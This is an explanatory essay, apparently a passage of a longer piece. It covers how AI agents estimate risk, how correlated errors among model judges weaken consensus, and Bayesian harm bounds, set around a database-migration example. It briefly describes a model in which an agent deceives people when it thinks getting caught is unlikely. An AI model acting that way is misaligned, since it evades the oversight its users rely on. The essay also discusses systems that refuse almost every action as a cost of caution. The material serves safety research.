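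The agent mainly got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. Training did not make it better at telling its successful attempts at a task from its failed attempts at the same task. An agent trained like this might learn that moving a live database often goes wrong, and warn the engineer about the whole job, without noticing that this copy had left out three months of orders. She could still use the warning to decide which jobs to check.

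It is unclear how such an agent would behave on an unfamiliar server. The 128 new tasks came from the same game as the training tasks. When Hathidara repeated the experiment in a text adventure called TextWorld, the agent trained there from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether its confidence would carry over to a new setting. The agent got better at telling attempts at the same task apart in the first few steps, but a comparison with a control agent couldn't establish that the confidence reward caused this. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to draw any conclusion. Each version of the training also ran only once.

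The choice of scoring rule mattered less than the theory might suggest. In a separate experiment on recorded shopping runs, the improper rule 1 − |c − Y| taught the agent to rank steps about as well as the Brier score did. This may be because ranking requires only that the agent be more confident where it should be. But to compare the agent's stated probability with a 1% limit, the engineer needs that probability to be accurate.

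### When do three reports count as three?

If the engineer doubts one agent, she can ask others. Suppose three honest agents each miss 20% of dangers, and she blocks an action if any of them warns her. If they miss dangers independently, all three will miss a given danger 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Of 50 harmful actions, an average of 0.4 will get through, compared with 10 if she relies on a single agent.

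Now suppose that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share, such as the assumption that "finished" means everything copied. In the other 85% of cases each agent independently misses 5 in 85, so the probability that all three miss a danger is

0.15 + 0.85 × (5/85)³ ≈ 0.15.

Seven or eight of the 50 harmful actions now get through, and adding a hundred more agents with the same blind spot would leave that number almost unchanged.

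Adding agents also adds false alarms. If each agent independently warns about 5% of safe actions, and one warning is enough to block an action, three agents will block 14% of safe actions. The engineer could require two warnings before blocking anything, but she would then let through about 10% of dangerous actions, even if the agents' errors were independent.

Researchers have measured how far models share errors when they judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent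 ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

This number describes how much independent information the judges provide, and it doesn't directly predict how often their majority will be right.

Choosing leading models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared errors about as strongly as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Smaller open models shared few errors with the leading ones, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

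Unanimous agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Some of the sentences can be read in more than one way, so a "wrong" answer may only be one that most people didn't choose.

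A lone dissenting agent can be right when the majority is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on legal questions with several possible answers, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If one agent warns about the new server, the engineer would do better to check it than to go with the majority, provided that she doesn't get more warnings than she can follow up.

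She can also make the reports more independent by giving the agents different evidence. One might read the program's output, another count the tables on the new server, and a third try to look up last week's orders there. Even if all three ran on the same model, only the first agent's report would depend on what "finished" means. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how often models err together on a small set of cases with trusted answers. That would help her only if the cases included the kind of danger she worries about.

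### Listening to the most worried theory

A single system can also average over several theories of how the world works, as Scientist AI does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that this lets the system reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations of its safety rules. But a serious possibility counts for little in the average if the system considers it unlikely. In the earlier example, the system gave a 10% probability to the theory that the program skips tables in use. If it had given that theory only 0.5%, the average risk would also have been 0.5%, below the engineer's limit of 1%, and the system would have allowed the deletion.

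Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious estimate of risk. They start with several theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Their method uses the highest risk that any of these theories predicts, which can't be lower than the correct estimate. Following the majority would be less safe because most of the theories may be wrong. In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method drops the least plausible ones. Otherwise a single implausible theory could block every action.

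To decide which theories to keep, the system lists them from most to least probable given the evidence. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Let π be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any evidence. If α is smaller than δπ, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment and for every action:

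true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof is short.

1. Evidence can count against the true theory for a while, by bad luck. But the chance that it ever pushes the theory's probability below δπ is at most δ.
2. If this never happens, the true theory's probability stays above α. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the system always keeps the true one.
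3. The highest risk among the theories kept is then at least as high as the risk under the true theory, because the true theory is one of them.

Suppose the program does skip tables in use. The system initially gave this theory a 2% probability, and a run of complete backups then lowered it to 0.5%. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the system sets α at 0.0009, it keeps the theory, puts the risk of harm at 100%, and refuses to delete the database.

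The bound holds even when the agent's own actions change what it observes, but it doesn't rule out harm. If the limit allows a 10% risk of harm per action, an agent that takes 25 actions at that risk has a 93% chance of doing harm at least once. Nobody knows π, because nobody knows which theory is true, so the developer has to make α small enough for the least likely theory they want protection against. A smaller α makes the system refuse more.

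Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simple game where an agent repeatedly chose one of ten options. It earned a reward each time, but a reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the system refused almost everything, so it had few explosions and earned little. With α close to 1, it seldom refused and often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a system that averaged over its theories, and sometimes worse. The possibilities the system considered always included the true rule of the game, so the experiment didn't test what happens when that rule is missing.

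### What if the true theory is missing?

The proof fails if the system gave the true theory a probability of zero, because no evidence can then raise it. Using the theory that predicts the most harm is then no better than averaging the theories' predictions, since it is possible that none of the theories predicts harm.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is among the theories a system considers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this assumption matters more for actions than for predictions. Without it, a Bayesian system can still predict nearly as well as the best of its theories, but the existing proofs that it will act well no longer apply. For example, the theory that the program copies everything may predict the word "finished" perfectly every night, and its error does no damage until somebody deletes the old database.

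One response is to consider a vast range of theories. The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues allows any theory that can be written in words, mathematics or computer code, and gives shorter ones more weight. These would surely include the truth about the copying program, but a system with limited computing time might never find it. Bengio and colleagues write that honesty in their sense "allows for fallibility", and they leave open whether the available data are enough to reveal the hazards that matter.

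*SafeCommit* (2026) reduces the number of possibilities a system has to consider by treating two possible worlds as one if the same actions are safe in both. If a table is missing, the engineer shouldn't delete the database, whether the table holds orders or invoices, so the system only has to consider the possibility that some table is missing. If the system overlooks a possibility that would change which actions are safe, an added error term weakens the guarantee. A guarantee for each decision also doesn't necessarily give a useful one for a long job, in which the agent makes many decisions and changes its memory after each.

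*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents whose theories can leave unknown matters open without assigning them probabilities. Such an agent chooses the plan with the best worst case across the possibilities left open. If its theory covered tables that nobody was using and left the others open, it would keep the old database. But this helps only if the theory leaves open whatever the agent may be wrong about, and an agent that is certain what "finished" means doesn't leave that meaning open.

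*Epistemic Traps* (2026) suggests restricting what an agent can believe. In its model, an agent deceives people if it thinks its chance of getting caught is low enough. If it can't believe the chance is that low, it never deceives anyone, however lax the supervision really is. A developer might similarly build an agent that can't believe an unchecked deletion is safe. That agent would have kept the old database, but its honest warnings would sometimes overstate the danger, so the engineer would learn less from them.

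An agent could also hand over to a person when it is unsure. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its goal look risky. The paper proves that, when acting on its own, the agent won't cause any event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. Nobody has yet found a version that a computer could run. Even with such a version, the guarantee would depend on the mentor's beliefs. If the engineer acting as mentor also thinks that "finished" means everything copied, she may delete a live database herself, and after that the guarantee would no longer stop the agent from deleting one.
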